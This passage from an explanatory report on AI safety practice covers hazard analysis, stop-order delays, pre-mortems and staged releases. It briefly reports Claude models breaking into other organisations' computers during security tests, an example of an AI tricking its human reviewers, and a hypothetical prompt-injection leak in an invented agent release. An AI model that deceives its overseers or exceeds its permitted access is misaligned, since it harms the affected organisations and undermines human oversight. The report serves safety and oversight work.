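Delay deserves a calculation of its own. A stop order works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm.

Suppose someone reads the samples every eight hours, the engineer needs 30 minutes to investigate, reaching the research lead for permission takes two hours, and the shutdown takes ten minutes. In the worst case, the run continues for 10 hours and 40 minutes after the first bad sample. If harm would come after six hours, a faster shutdown would not prevent it. Reading samples every hour cuts the delay to 3 hours and 40 minutes, and also letting the engineer stop the run without permission cuts it to 1 hour and 40 minutes. These figures are estimates until the team rehearses with a planted fault.

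Every person and program in this scenario may be following instructions, so the analysis leads to changes in the arrangement: approval lapses whenever the code changes, raters can halt a run, and the run cannot restart automatically until someone has recorded the cause. The team might also make the run pause every hour unless fresh samples pass a check. On the same principle, Yudkowsky prefers systems that wait for an operator's approval to systems that rely on the operator to object in time.

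### Hazard analysis at AI developers

Mylius found that AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts to identify hazards, but no systematic method. He applied STPA to an existing outline of a safety argument for an AI agent that does research inside a company. He concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured search may miss, and suggested that language models could do a growing share of the work. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds that commands with the wrong timing or duration may be especially hard to prevent, because people and AI systems can work at such different speeds.

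Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues made the broadest recent attempt in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). They used public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading developer might supervise AI agents that write its code, then applied STPA and two related methods. Using STPA, they highlighted the risk that a stop order arrives after the agent has already done something harmful. This could happen without any part breaking, because of a slow approval procedure or a warning that sits in a queue.

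Carlucci and colleagues also found that the published frameworks name someone who can expand a model's use inside the company before an audit is complete. The frameworks mention the power to pause or restrict a model and the duty to report incidents, but they don't assign either to anyone. The researchers note that companies may have given people these roles without saying so publicly.

Another of the methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is used to find problems that build up in ordinary work. Here it produced a scenario similar to the normalisation of deviance. A company's internal policies govern the agent, the engineers who use it, the review of its code and the monitoring of its actions. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and leave review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each step would be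 reasonable, but together they would weaken all the safeguards. The analysis also suggested that even a careful reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code may end up checking whether the code fits the explanation, and so lose some independence.

Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company to confirm or rank these possibilities. They concede that other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards, so STPA has the same problem that divided the two hospital teams. They used language models to suggest some scenarios, which may have skewed the selection. They discarded two ideas, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance.

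To find out which of the remaining hazards are real, they recommend that developers regularly report to auditors how long it takes to intervene after an alert, how much AI-written code each reviewer has to handle, and how many exceptions to the rules are in force and how old they are.

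## How to run a pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. The exercise takes an hour or less and needs only paper, a whiteboard and people who know the plan. By comparison, Google's pilot of STPA took two engineers five months of part-time work. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, developed the pre-mortem because team members often see a weakness in a plan and keep quiet about it.

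In a class he taught in 2022, Klein demonstrated how people keep doubts to themselves, according to McDermott (2023), who attended. He gave everyone time to read the agenda, which had some oddities, and asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke. When he then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, people quickly raised their hands. They would have risked very little by speaking up. In a project team, where an objection may annoy a manager or delay a colleague's work, people are probably more tempted to stay silent.

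### Klein's procedure

Klein set out the steps in a 2003 book, from which Anecdote's *The PreMortem* reproduces them, and gave a shorter version in the Harvard Business Review (Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*). They run as follows:

1. Explain the plan. People who do not know what is supposed to happen can only offer worries that would fit any project.
2. Announce that the plan has failed. Klein pretends to look into a crystal ball and see a total, embarrassing disaster, after which the team members no longer talk to each other. The ball is a cheap model that does not show the cause, so the team has to supply it.
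3. Have everyone write down reasons for the failure, alone and in silence, for two or three minutes. Klein particularly wants the reasons that people would normally leave out as impolitic.
4. Go round the room and take one reason from each person, starting with the project manager. Each reason must be new, and someone writes it on the whiteboard. The rounds continue until nobody has anything left to add.
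5. Revise the plan. The team deals with the two or three most worrying reasons first and arranges another meeting for the rest.
6. Take the list out again every three or four months, so that people recognise early signs of trouble.

The announcement in the second step distinguishes a pre-mortem from simply asking what could go wrong. *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout, gives Klein's explanation that people who worry about a plan still assume it will work, which unconsciously limits what they look for. Stating the failure as a fact removes that assumption.

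A pre-mortem also makes criticism more acceptable. McKinsey Quarterly's *Premortems* says that teams are usually most harmonious at the start of a project, so anyone who raises a problem can seem disloyal. Once the leader has announced an imagined failure, explaining it is everyone's job, and a person who finds a good reason looks clever. McKinsey's consultants have seen team members compete to raise the most worrying issue.

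Participants write before they talk because the first speaker tends to set the subject. If an engineer starts with slow servers, the next few people will probably talk about servers too, and the lawyer may decide that her worry is irrelevant. Silent writing gives her the same few minutes as everyone else, and reading from a list takes less courage than interrupting a discussion. Having each person read one reason at a time prevents a talkative person from using up the hour. Permanent Equity's *How to Conduct a Pre-Mortem*, a guide from an investment firm, has the project lead speak first to set the tone. This will help only if the lead offers something uncomfortable, such as a deadline she promised without asking the engineers.

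McDermott adds a second round, in which people write for two minutes about what they could do to make a fiasco less likely. The meeting then ends with practical offers from people who know the work.

Klein's own examples show how a pre-mortem can help people raise problems they did not mention in the opening meeting. One team was preparing software for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had been silent throughout a long opening meeting said in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had already created a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another organisation, nobody mentioned time limits during a 90-minute opening meeting. In the pre-mortem, a senior executive suggested that the project had failed because the team could not prepare a business case before an approaching corporate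 review.

In both cases, people in the room already had the information the team needed. A pre-mortem is much less likely to reveal a hazard that none of them suspects, which is one reason to combine it with a hazard analysis. Klein chose these stories to promote his method, so they are weak evidence of how often it works. The next section covers experiments that address that question.

### Choosing the time, the people and the format

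A team should hold the exercise when the plan is detailed enough to criticise but still easy to change. This timing is difficult because plans get harder to change as they become more detailed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends a pre-mortem before development of an AI model begins. At that stage the team can still decide not to build the model, but knows little about how it will behave. Just before release, the team knows far more but may have promised customers a date. A large project can justify two sessions, one before work starts and another when the release plan has been written but the date can still change.

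Klein designed the exercise for the people who will carry out the plan, who know its weak points and can repair them. He regards red teams, in which outsiders look for flaws, as too expensive to meet often. But insiders also share assumptions, so a few guests who know the plan's context but did not write it can help at little cost. For red teams, Majumdar and colleagues suggest policy experts to spot conflicts with regulations and specialists in the field of use to judge real-world effects. A large project might also run separate sessions and compare the lists, since two teams can overlook different failures, as the hospital teams did.

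The session leader needs the authority to get the plan changed and enough distance from it not to defend it. Few people have both, so it makes sense to divide the job. A facilitator from another team can keep time and record the reasons, while the project manager reads first and is responsible for revising the plan. In an example from McKinsey Quarterly, the project leader ran the whole session himself. This is simpler, but the leader must then resist answering each criticism as it comes up.

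In Klein's rounds, everyone knows who gave each reason, so the others can ask questions and the person gets credit for a good observation. Anonymous cards suit a team that fears its manager, but a reason such as "the supplier's tests are unreliable" is hard to act on if nobody can ask the writer for details. In a team of six, colleagues can often guess who wrote a card from its subject. A facilitator can collect awkward reasons privately beforehand and add them to the whiteboard during the rounds.

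Imagining a single, unspecified disaster keeps the team's search for causes as wide as possible. A team can instead imagine several specific failures in turn, such as a leak of private data and then a product that nobody uses. The team is then less likely to overlook an important type of loss, but it may stop looking outside the chosen types.

In *The Birthday Cake Exercise for Premortems*, Dellanna warns against becoming too specific too early. He asked workshop participants what could have gone wrong with the cake at his mother's birthday party, and someone suggested an allergic reaction. He would first write down that the cake made her ill, then ask for all the ways that could happen. This question also brings up expired ingredients and poor refrigeration.

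Klein's company, ShadowBox, teaches other variants in *The Power of Pre-mortems*, including one that weighs the risks of a plan against the risks of doing nothing. That variant would suit a security update, because delaying the update can also cause harm.

### Ranking the reasons

A session can easily produce 30 reasons, too many for a team to deal with at once. In *When Leadership Blocks Your Pre-Mortem*, Wolpers (2025) groups similar reasons and has the team vote on the critical ones. Voting is quick, but it favours problems that many people recognise. The laptop problem in Klein's example might have received a single vote, from the only person who knew about it. The team should therefore hear a short explanation of each reason before voting.

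Scoring is slower but makes people say why they are worried. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A rare catastrophe (1 × 5) and an almost certain nuisance (5 × 1) therefore get the same score, as can happen with the risk priority number in FMEA. The lowest likelihood score also covers everything below 5%, so a catastrophe with a 4% chance scores the same as one with a one-in-a-million chance. By contrast, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which catastrophic severity is enough to make a failure an extreme priority, although its likelihood is low but not zero. In the example, an AI system learns in training to trick its human reviewers and later takes harmful actions.

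For a pre-mortem, it is usually enough to sort the failures by severity, then by likelihood, and then by how hard they would be to notice in time. The team can rate each of these as high, medium or low, without multiplying scores.

### An invented example: releasing an AI agent

Suppose a shop is about to release an AI agent that answers customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds of up to $200. The agent will handle 3,000 conversations a day. Two weeks before the release, eight people meet: the product lead, three engineers, a security specialist, a lawyer and two members of the support staff. A facilitator from another department tells them that three months have passed, the company has switched the agent off for good, and newspapers have reported the story. The team sorts its eight main reasons for the failure as follows.

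| Why the release failed | Severity | Likelihood | Noticing it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer hid instructions in a message, and the agent sent out another customer's records | High | Medium | Hard |
| Only one engineer could switch the agent off, and she was on a flight | High | Medium | Hard |
| The payment service was slow, so the agent tried again and paid refunds twice | Medium | High | Hard |
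| Staff approved the agent's decisions without reading them because the queue was long | Medium | Medium | Hard |
| The supplier updated the model, and the agent began to misread complaints | Medium | Medium | Fairly easy |
| The agent cancelled orders for customers who had only asked how to cancel | Medium | Low | Easy |
| The agent quoted an old returns policy | Low | High | Easy |
| Customers disliked the agent and asked for a person | Low | Medium | Easy |

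Six people had written down the old returns policy, which would have won a vote. Only one member of the support staff, who works at weekends, had thought of the off switch. The team gives each of the first three reasons an owner, a test and a condition for stopping.

| Failure | Owner | Test before release | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked records | Amina, security specialist | Testers send 200 messages with hidden instructions, and no reply contains another customer's data | One confirmed leak switches the agent off |
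| No one to switch it off | Tom, support manager | On a Saturday night, without warning, the person on duty stops a test copy within ten minutes | The agent does not run when nobody trained is on duty |
| Double refunds | Jana, payments engineer | Engineers interrupt the payment service during 100 test refunds, and none goes out twice | One double refund, or more than $5,000 of refunds in an hour, halts all payments |

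Amina points out that her test proves less than it seems to. When a test finds no failures in *n* independent attempts, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is

3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%.

If 30 customers a day tried the trick, a rate of 1.5% would produce about one leak every two days. Real attackers may also be more inventive than the testers. The team therefore changes the record storage system so that the agent can open only the logged-in customer's records, whatever instructions a message contains. The test then checks that this restriction works. Jana similarly gives each refund a unique number, which the payment service will accept only once.

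The stopping conditions also depend on records of what the agent does. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which includes a checklist for organisations, recommends recording every reasoning step, tool call and observation. It also recommends deciding which actions need human review beforehand, which afterwards and which not at all. The team decides that a person must approve refunds above $50.

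The changes take longer than two weeks, so the product lead delays the release by ten days. The team leaves the other five reasons for a meeting the following Tuesday. Her willingness to delay the release is a better sign of a useful pre-mortem than the number of reasons listed.

### How pre-mortems go wrong

Pre-mortems often produce reasons that would fit any project. McDermott tells participants to go beyond "budget, time, or management". Wolpers finds the same five entries again and again in company risk registers, including "scope creep" and "resource constraints", and calls them too generic to act on. A facilitator can ask what exactly happened, who noticed first and what they saw. "Poor communication" may then become "the night shift did not know that the refund limit had changed", which someone can fix. These questions should come after the first rounds, or they will narrow the discussion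 too early, a problem Dellanna warns about.

Sometimes a company has already made its decision and holds the pre-mortem only to make that decision look careful. The lead explains why each reason for failure is already under control, and nothing on the whiteboard could delay the release. Product on Purpose, an online guide for product managers, calls this laundering a decision. Klein similarly says that conventional problem analysis often comes with a subtle message that nobody should find anything serious enough to stop the project. A simple check is to ask the lead beforehand what finding would change the plan. If she cannot name one, the team should wait until there is a real decision to make or use the hour for something else.

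Other sessions produce good reasons why the project might fail, but a month later no task, test or budget has changed. Majumdar and colleagues argue that a red team's findings need to be tracked, ranked and fixed, and that the fixes need to be checked for new problems. They call the work "performative" without these steps. A pre-mortem needs the same follow-up. Without it, a pre-mortem may even do harm, because managers can cite the session as evidence that they took the risks seriously.

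The hardest fault to correct is a leader who punishes candour. In the session, people give only uncontroversial reasons for the failure and pause for a long time, then talk more frankly in the corridor. Imagining that the plan has failed gives people an excuse to speak, but a manager can still remember who criticised a favourite idea. McKinsey Quarterly therefore overstates the case when it claims that the structure of a pre-mortem makes it safe to identify problems. Anonymous cards or a session without the manager may help with one plan, but people will still withhold their doubts about the next.

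Leaders may also refuse to hold a pre-mortem. Wolpers reports three common objections: there is no time, imagining failure will demotivate people, and the organisation already manages its risks. He sees all three as signs of a dysfunctional culture, which is too harsh on the third. A team that has just completed a thorough hazard analysis might learn little from a pre-mortem. It can find out in an hour by holding one and counting the serious reasons for failure that its analysis missed.

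Experienced professionals make these mistakes too. Klein and two former investors wrote a paper about the misuse of pre-mortems on Wall Street, according to *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, Capital Allocators' interview with Klein.

### Use by AI developers and governments

AI developers are often advised to hold pre-mortems, but there is very little public evidence that they do. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommended them as a way to plan for worst cases, and Majumdar and colleagues also did so in 2025, but no leading developer appears to have published an account of one. Developers may hold more pre-mortems than they report, since an hour-long internal meeting leaves few traces. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) does suggest a wider gap, noting that AI risk assessment does not yet make wide use of structured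 methods for foreseeing risks, such as scenario analysis and threat modelling, which the nuclear and aviation industries often use.

The British government has documented a method similar to a pre-mortem. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) grew out of developing Assist, an AI tool that more than 200 government organisations use. The developers had few past accidents to learn from, so they invented scenarios in which well-meaning staff cause harm. In one, an analyst with an urgent deadline copies plausible AI text into a briefing, and others cite it before anyone discovers that it is wrong. Like a pre-mortem, the scenario traces a failure back to ordinary decisions. But the developers built their scenarios from behavioural science and thought experiments, while Klein's method collects a project team's private doubts.

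Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reports that leading AI companies have held war games about the public reaction to a catastrophe. In these exercises, the companies rehearse what to do after a disaster rather than look for its causes.

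## What experiments show about pre-mortems

Klein's stories cannot show whether an hour of ordinary discussion would have worked as well as a pre-mortem. Researchers have run about a dozen experiments on pre-mortems since 2010. Most were small, and many used students.

These experiments measured different things, and popular accounts tend to mix them up. A pre-mortem could lead people to list more reasons for failure, list better reasons, feel less confident in the plan, or fail less often. The strongest evidence is that pre-mortems lower confidence. The evidence that people list more reasons is mixed, and only one experiment supports the claim that they list better ones. One small field experiment suggests that teams make fewer mistakes, but nobody has tested whether pre-mortems prevent serious accidents.

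### More reasons, and the 30% claim

The most quoted figure on pre-mortems comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which did not test pre-mortems. Klein cited it in 2007 when he wrote that prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened, improves "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. The behavioural economist Jason Collins points out in his online notes on the pre-mortem that people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess how good the reasons were.

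Someone who would otherwise have listed ten reasons would therefore list thirteen. The extra three might include the one that later causes the project to fail, or they might all be irrelevant. To find out, the researchers would have needed plans that had failed for known reasons.

In the 1989 experiments, people gave more reasons for an event when it was presented as certain, whether it was set in the past or the future. Klein's wording also suggests, by contrast, that looking back from the future is what helps. If the experiments are right, a facilitator who says "this plan will definitely fail, so tell me why" should get about as many reasons as one who pretends to look back from next year, and more than one who asks what might go wrong. The time frame may still affect which causes people think of. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, researchers asked people to imagine succeeding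 or failing in the past, present or future, and concluded that distance in time changes how lasting the causes seem.

The 30% finding was about how many reasons people listed, but later writers have sometimes overstated it. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as a gain in the ability to identify reasons. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health paper from 2026, describes a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes.

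Direct tests of the pre-mortem have had conflicting results on whether it helps people think of more reasons a plan might fail. Elizabeth Veinott, a psychologist who had worked with Klein, supervised two experiments at Michigan Technological University that compared it with the Worst-Case Scenario Method, another way of getting people to think about a plan going badly. In one, 72 members of university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions people gave, although the reasons fell into different categories. In the other, 82 people worked alone or in groups on a complicated plan that was new to them, and those who used the pre-mortem gave more reasons.

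The pre-mortem may help more when people do not know the plan well, but this is only a guess, because the experiments differed in other ways too. If so, it helps less for the people Klein designed it for, who know their plan from the inside. Any exercise that makes people picture a bad outcome might also provide most of the benefit.

### Better reasons

A longer list is useful only if it contains something worth acting on. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's 2018 dissertation, reports an experiment comparing the pre-mortem with brainstorming, which Gallop and two colleagues had published in 2016. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned one of the two techniques and then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which sets off an explosive near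 its target, to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse.

A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. They counted a risk as a "quality risk" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. Changes to the plan had to reach the same mark for creativity and usefulness. The scenario came from a real case, so the panel could also check each list for "black swans", the researchers' term for dangerous, hard-to-predict risks that people had missed at the time. The pre-mortem teams found more quality risks, proposed more effective changes and were better at finding the black swans.

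This is the most informative of the laboratory experiments because its check for black swans compares the teams' lists with what a real project overlooked. But 101 people in teams of that size make only 17 to 25 teams, and all of them worked on the same torpedo scenario. Another scenario might have favoured brainstorming. The dissertation reports that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests it was not superior in all.

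The scoring also rewarded originality, but the most dangerous risk is not always original. Both hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied overlooked the risk of missed doses. A team that listed it would have scored well for plausibility under this scoring, but probably badly for creativity.

Brainstorming is also a weak comparison. *Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, cites a review of experiments in which groups that brainstormed together produced fewer distinct ideas than people working alone. If Gallop's pre-mortem teams wrote in silence first, as Klein recommends, and the brainstorming teams did not, the silence may explain part of the pre-mortem teams' advantage. In a fairer test, both groups would write in silence and only one would be told that the plan had failed.

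### Lower confidence

In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. The students evaluated it under five conditions, including a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons alone and a general critique. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after the pre-mortem as after either kind of list. When the students then wrote down solutions, their confidence rose again, most of all in the pre-mortem group. Veinott and colleagues attributed the initial fall to the way a pre-mortem treats failure as certain and keeps people's attention on the reasons for it.

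Keysor and colleagues found a similar fall in confidence with a more familiar plan. They asked 53 students to imagine that their university had emailed them about a possible security breach and given them five days to change their passwords. Some students did a pre-mortem, imagining that the plan had failed completely. Others imagined that it had succeeded completely or did an unrelated task. All rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after. Confidence fell 0.81 standard deviations more in the pre-mortem group than in the others, which psychologists would call a large effect.

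In a second experiment, Keysor and colleagues had 43 students hold a pre-mortem either alone or in a group, and found no significant difference in confidence. They took this to mean that working in a group did no harm. But with about 21 people in each condition, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.85 standard deviations or more, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also concluded that a small change in procedure had led to better ideas, although the results they reported were ratings of confidence and understanding.

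The best-supported finding about pre-mortems is probably that they lower people's confidence in a plan. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Nobody knew how likely the lockdown plan or the password plan was to work, so it is unclear whether people were overconfident.

Confidence may also fall after a pre-mortem simply because people have explained an imagined failure. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who explain an imagined outcome come to see it as more likely, whatever the outcome is. A pre-mortem might therefore lower confidence in a sound plan as much as in a flawed one. Researchers could test this by comparing a sound plan with a version that has serious flaws planted in it. If the exercise helps people judge the plan, their confidence should fall further for the flawed version. No pre-mortem experiment appears to have made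 this comparison.

In related work, two psychologists reported in 2004 that students stopped being overconfident about an approaching exam after listing reasons why they might do badly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues tried to repeat this result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018) and failed. This is not direct evidence against the pre-mortem, because the students considered only that they might do badly, whereas a pre-mortem asks people to assume that failure has already happened. If that certainty is what makes the exercise work, a version without it could well have no effect.

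### Blaming the weather

The largest experiments give the strongest reason for caution. *Problems with Premortems*, a conference poster by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports a pilot and three preregistered studies, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before they began. In the pilot, 85 people solved anagrams. In the main studies, 937 people predicted basketball playoffs, 708 made fantasy football predictions and 615 pursued a health goal. All participants except those pursuing the health goal earned money according to how well they did.

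Each participant made a prediction or set a goal, and most then wrote at least two reasons for an imagined result. The pre-mortem group explained a failure. Another group explained a success, an exercise that Gandhi and colleagues call a preparade. A third group imagined a result without being steered towards success or failure, and a fourth skipped the exercise. Each study used three of these four conditions. Participants could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction, and they reported how confident they were.

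Confidence was again lower after the pre-mortem, especially compared with the preparade. But people who imagined a failure tended to blame it on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and said less about their own skill and effort. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving attribution bias. They also found no difference between the groups in what people did to improve their results. They conclude that organisations should be cautious about adopting the pre-mortem before anyone has fully investigated such side effects.

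The finding about blame should be interpreted cautiously. Part of the contrast with the preparade may arise because people who imagine a success like to credit their own skill. Outside causes are also sometimes the correct explanation. A fan who predicts a basketball series has no influence over the players, so bad luck is a good reason for being wrong.

A list full of outside causes is a problem, though, for a team that wants to prevent accidents. If the managers of the Herald of Free Enterprise had held a pre-mortem and stopped at the high tide, they would have missed the overworked crew and the pressure to keep to schedule. To counter this, a facilitator can ask, for each outside cause, what the team left undone that let it do so much damage. "A storm delayed the parts" may then become "we had one supplier and no spares". Nobody has tested whether this question removes the bias toward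 outside causes.

The lack of any effect on action matters more, because an exercise that leaves people less sure but doesn't change what they do has achieved nothing. This result is also more informative than the null result with 43 students, because groups of 200 to 300 people are large enough to reveal fairly small differences. The best defence of pre-mortems is that Gandhi and colleagues tested individuals and left it to them whether to act, whereas in Klein's version a team revises its plan as part of the exercise, with the project manager in the room. The poster is therefore evidence against holding a pre-mortem and leaving people to draw their own conclusions, but it is weaker evidence about sessions that end with named owners and deadlines.

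The work has remained at the conference stage. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) published an entry on it in the proceedings of the Academy of Management, which also gave the paper an award. Gandhi (2025) lists it in her CV under awards and talks, not under publications or working papers. Her Wharton faculty page, *Linnea Gandhi*, still showed no journal article on it in August 2026. Other researchers have had little chance to examine the data, although many sound studies never reach a journal.

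### A two-minute remedy for overconfidence

If a pre-mortem is mainly meant to make people less overconfident, there may be a quicker way to do that. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements such as "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined" were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time.

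Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gives and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and a lower score is better. Suppose that 57 out of 100 statements are true. An official who gives every one of them a 90% chance scores

0.57 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.354.

A colleague who gives every one a 60% chance scores

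0.57 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.6)² ≈ 0.246.

The colleague knows no more about the subject, but does much better by claiming less.

Before answering any questions, 689 officials chosen at random spent an average of two minutes reading an explanation, with a graph, of how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 officials who had not read it (lower is better), an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation. Friedman calculated that 91% of the gain came from greater caution. Even the officials who read the explanation scored worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to every question.

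Friedman could compare his participants' judgments with the truth, which was not possible in the experiments on pre-mortems and confidence. He found that they became more accurate as well as less sure. But they answered the survey only once, straight after reading the explanation, so the benefit may not have lasted. The remedy also depends on people being overconfident. Friedman mentions an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Reading his explanation would probably have made their forecasts worse.

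Training of this kind also does not identify reasons a plan might fail. A team may learn that it is usually too confident and still not know that only one engineer can switch off its new product. The two exercises could work well together, with the short training before people estimate the plan's chance of success and the pre-mortem to find out why it might fail.

Longer training can address another fault, confirmation bias, which is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested 71 analysts who help a European government assess national risks, and 118 master's students, before and after about 40 minutes of training. The training included a business case adapted from the decision to launch Challenger. Both groups showed less confirmation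 bias afterwards, but there was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice.

A team working to a deadline could try planning in reverse, from the finished project back to the present. *Backward planning* reports four experiments in which people who did this predicted longer completion times than people who planned forwards or in any order they liked. In one of the four, their predictions were also less biased.

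### Do plans fail less often?

The closest available evidence comes from an experiment on a challenge course for army cadets at Michigan Technological University. *Premortem light* (2016) reports 48 participants, and a later account reports 52. Small teams attempted six unfamiliar timed tasks, using a shortened pre-mortem on half of them and their usual method of checking a plan on the other half. They made fewer errors with the pre-mortem, were less likely to fixate on a single approach, and took no longer overall.

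Each team served as its own comparison, so the result cannot be due to one group having better cadets. Teams that had learned to imagine failure may also have kept doing so in the other tasks, which would have hidden some of the benefit. But 52 cadets in teams of four would make only 13 teams. Cadets on a challenge course also see their mistakes within minutes, whereas a pre-mortem on a large project has to find weaknesses that may do no harm for years.

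*Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023) tested a related exercise on more teams. In an "event preview", a team spends five to seven minutes discussing what it expects, what result it wants, what could help, what could get in the way, and what it will do. Unlike a pre-mortem, the exercise concentrates on success and has people talk from the start. In the experiment, 119 teams of three had a limited time to solve 20 puzzles. The 56 teams that held a preview solved 9.20 puzzles on average, compared with 8.03 for the 63 that did not.

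This is encouraging, but the true benefit could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 2.3 puzzles. The other teams had no discussion period, so a few minutes of any talk about the task might have helped as much. The researchers also excluded three teams from the preview group because their notes were missing or too brief, and they had no similar way to exclude careless teams from the other group. The experiment is useful here mainly because it shows that researchers can measure what teams achieve after a planning exercise, instead of asking how they feel about the plan.

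A trial of pre-mortems could do the same with real projects. Serious accidents are too rare to serve as the outcome, so the trial would need a more common failure. Software releases would suit it well, because companies make many of them and records show when a team withdrew one. The researchers would assign whole teams at random, because engineers who had held a pre-mortem for one release would probably remember it during the next. Half the teams would hold an hour-long pre-mortem. The others would also spend an hour on their plans and write in silence before speaking, but they would list what might go wrong without assuming that the release had failed. Both groups would then revise their plans and give each task an owner.

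The main measure would be the share of releases that a team withdraws within 30 days. It should come from automatic records, since people who have just imagined a failure may be quicker to notice and report one. Suppose that teams normally withdraw 20% of releases and that the researchers want to detect a fall to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual standard of significance, they would need about

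7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

releases in each group. Releases by the same team tend to resemble one another, which reduces the information in each. With ten releases per team and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement grows by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9,

to about 1,710 releases from 171 teams in each group. A very large company might manage this alone, and smaller ones could pool their results. If pre-mortems halved the number of withdrawn releases, about 40 teams in each group would be enough.

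The same trial could settle what the 1989 experiments left open. Before each release, the researchers would store the team's list of reasons and its estimate of the chance of success. After each withdrawal, someone who did not know which exercise the team had done would check whether the real cause was on the list. The researchers could also calculate Brier scores from the estimates, to see whether pre-mortems make people better at telling good plans from bad ones or only more pessimistic about all of them. A company too small for a trial can still keep its lists and check them after every failure. If the cause was usually on the list, the team is good at finding problems but bad at fixing them, and another pre-mortem will not help much.

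## Testing changes and releasing them in stages

A pre-mortem gives a team a list of guesses about how its plan might fail. The team can test many of these before anyone outside depends on the product. In a staged release, a small group gets a change first, and everyone else gets it only if checks pass. This limits the damage from faults that nobody guessed.

### What a test can show

Testers run a system in chosen conditions and compare what it does with what its makers want. One failure proves that something is wrong, either with the system or with the test. A pass proves much less, because a fault may appear in other conditions or in something nobody measured.

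Real use often differs from testing in ways that matter. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the most concerning behaviour in early trials of its model Claude Mythos Preview appeared when staff used it for complicated internal work, not in the company's suite of tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests that should detect this misbehaviour if it recurs, though they may miss other unexpected problems.

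A test also loses value once developers tune the product to pass it. To avoid this, Anthropic keeps its outermost checks out of training. When one of these checks reveals a problem, researchers build a small separate test that recreates it, try fixes on that test, and draw the training data for the fix from a third source. They can then still use the outer checks to find out whether the fix works in general.

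Passing tests is therefore only part of a careful release. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. State the property to protect, in words that someone else could check.
2. Test the pipeline, meaning the machinery that builds and delivers the product, as well as the product itself.
3. Have someone independent check the result.
4. Release the change in stages.
5. Decide before the release what would make the team withdraw it.

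The second step is easy to neglect because a faulty pipeline can produce a product that seems fine. The reward sign error of 2019 was a pipeline fault, but anyone who read the model's text could see that something was wrong. Errors that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 were much harder to notice.

### Why developers keep chains of thought away from the grader

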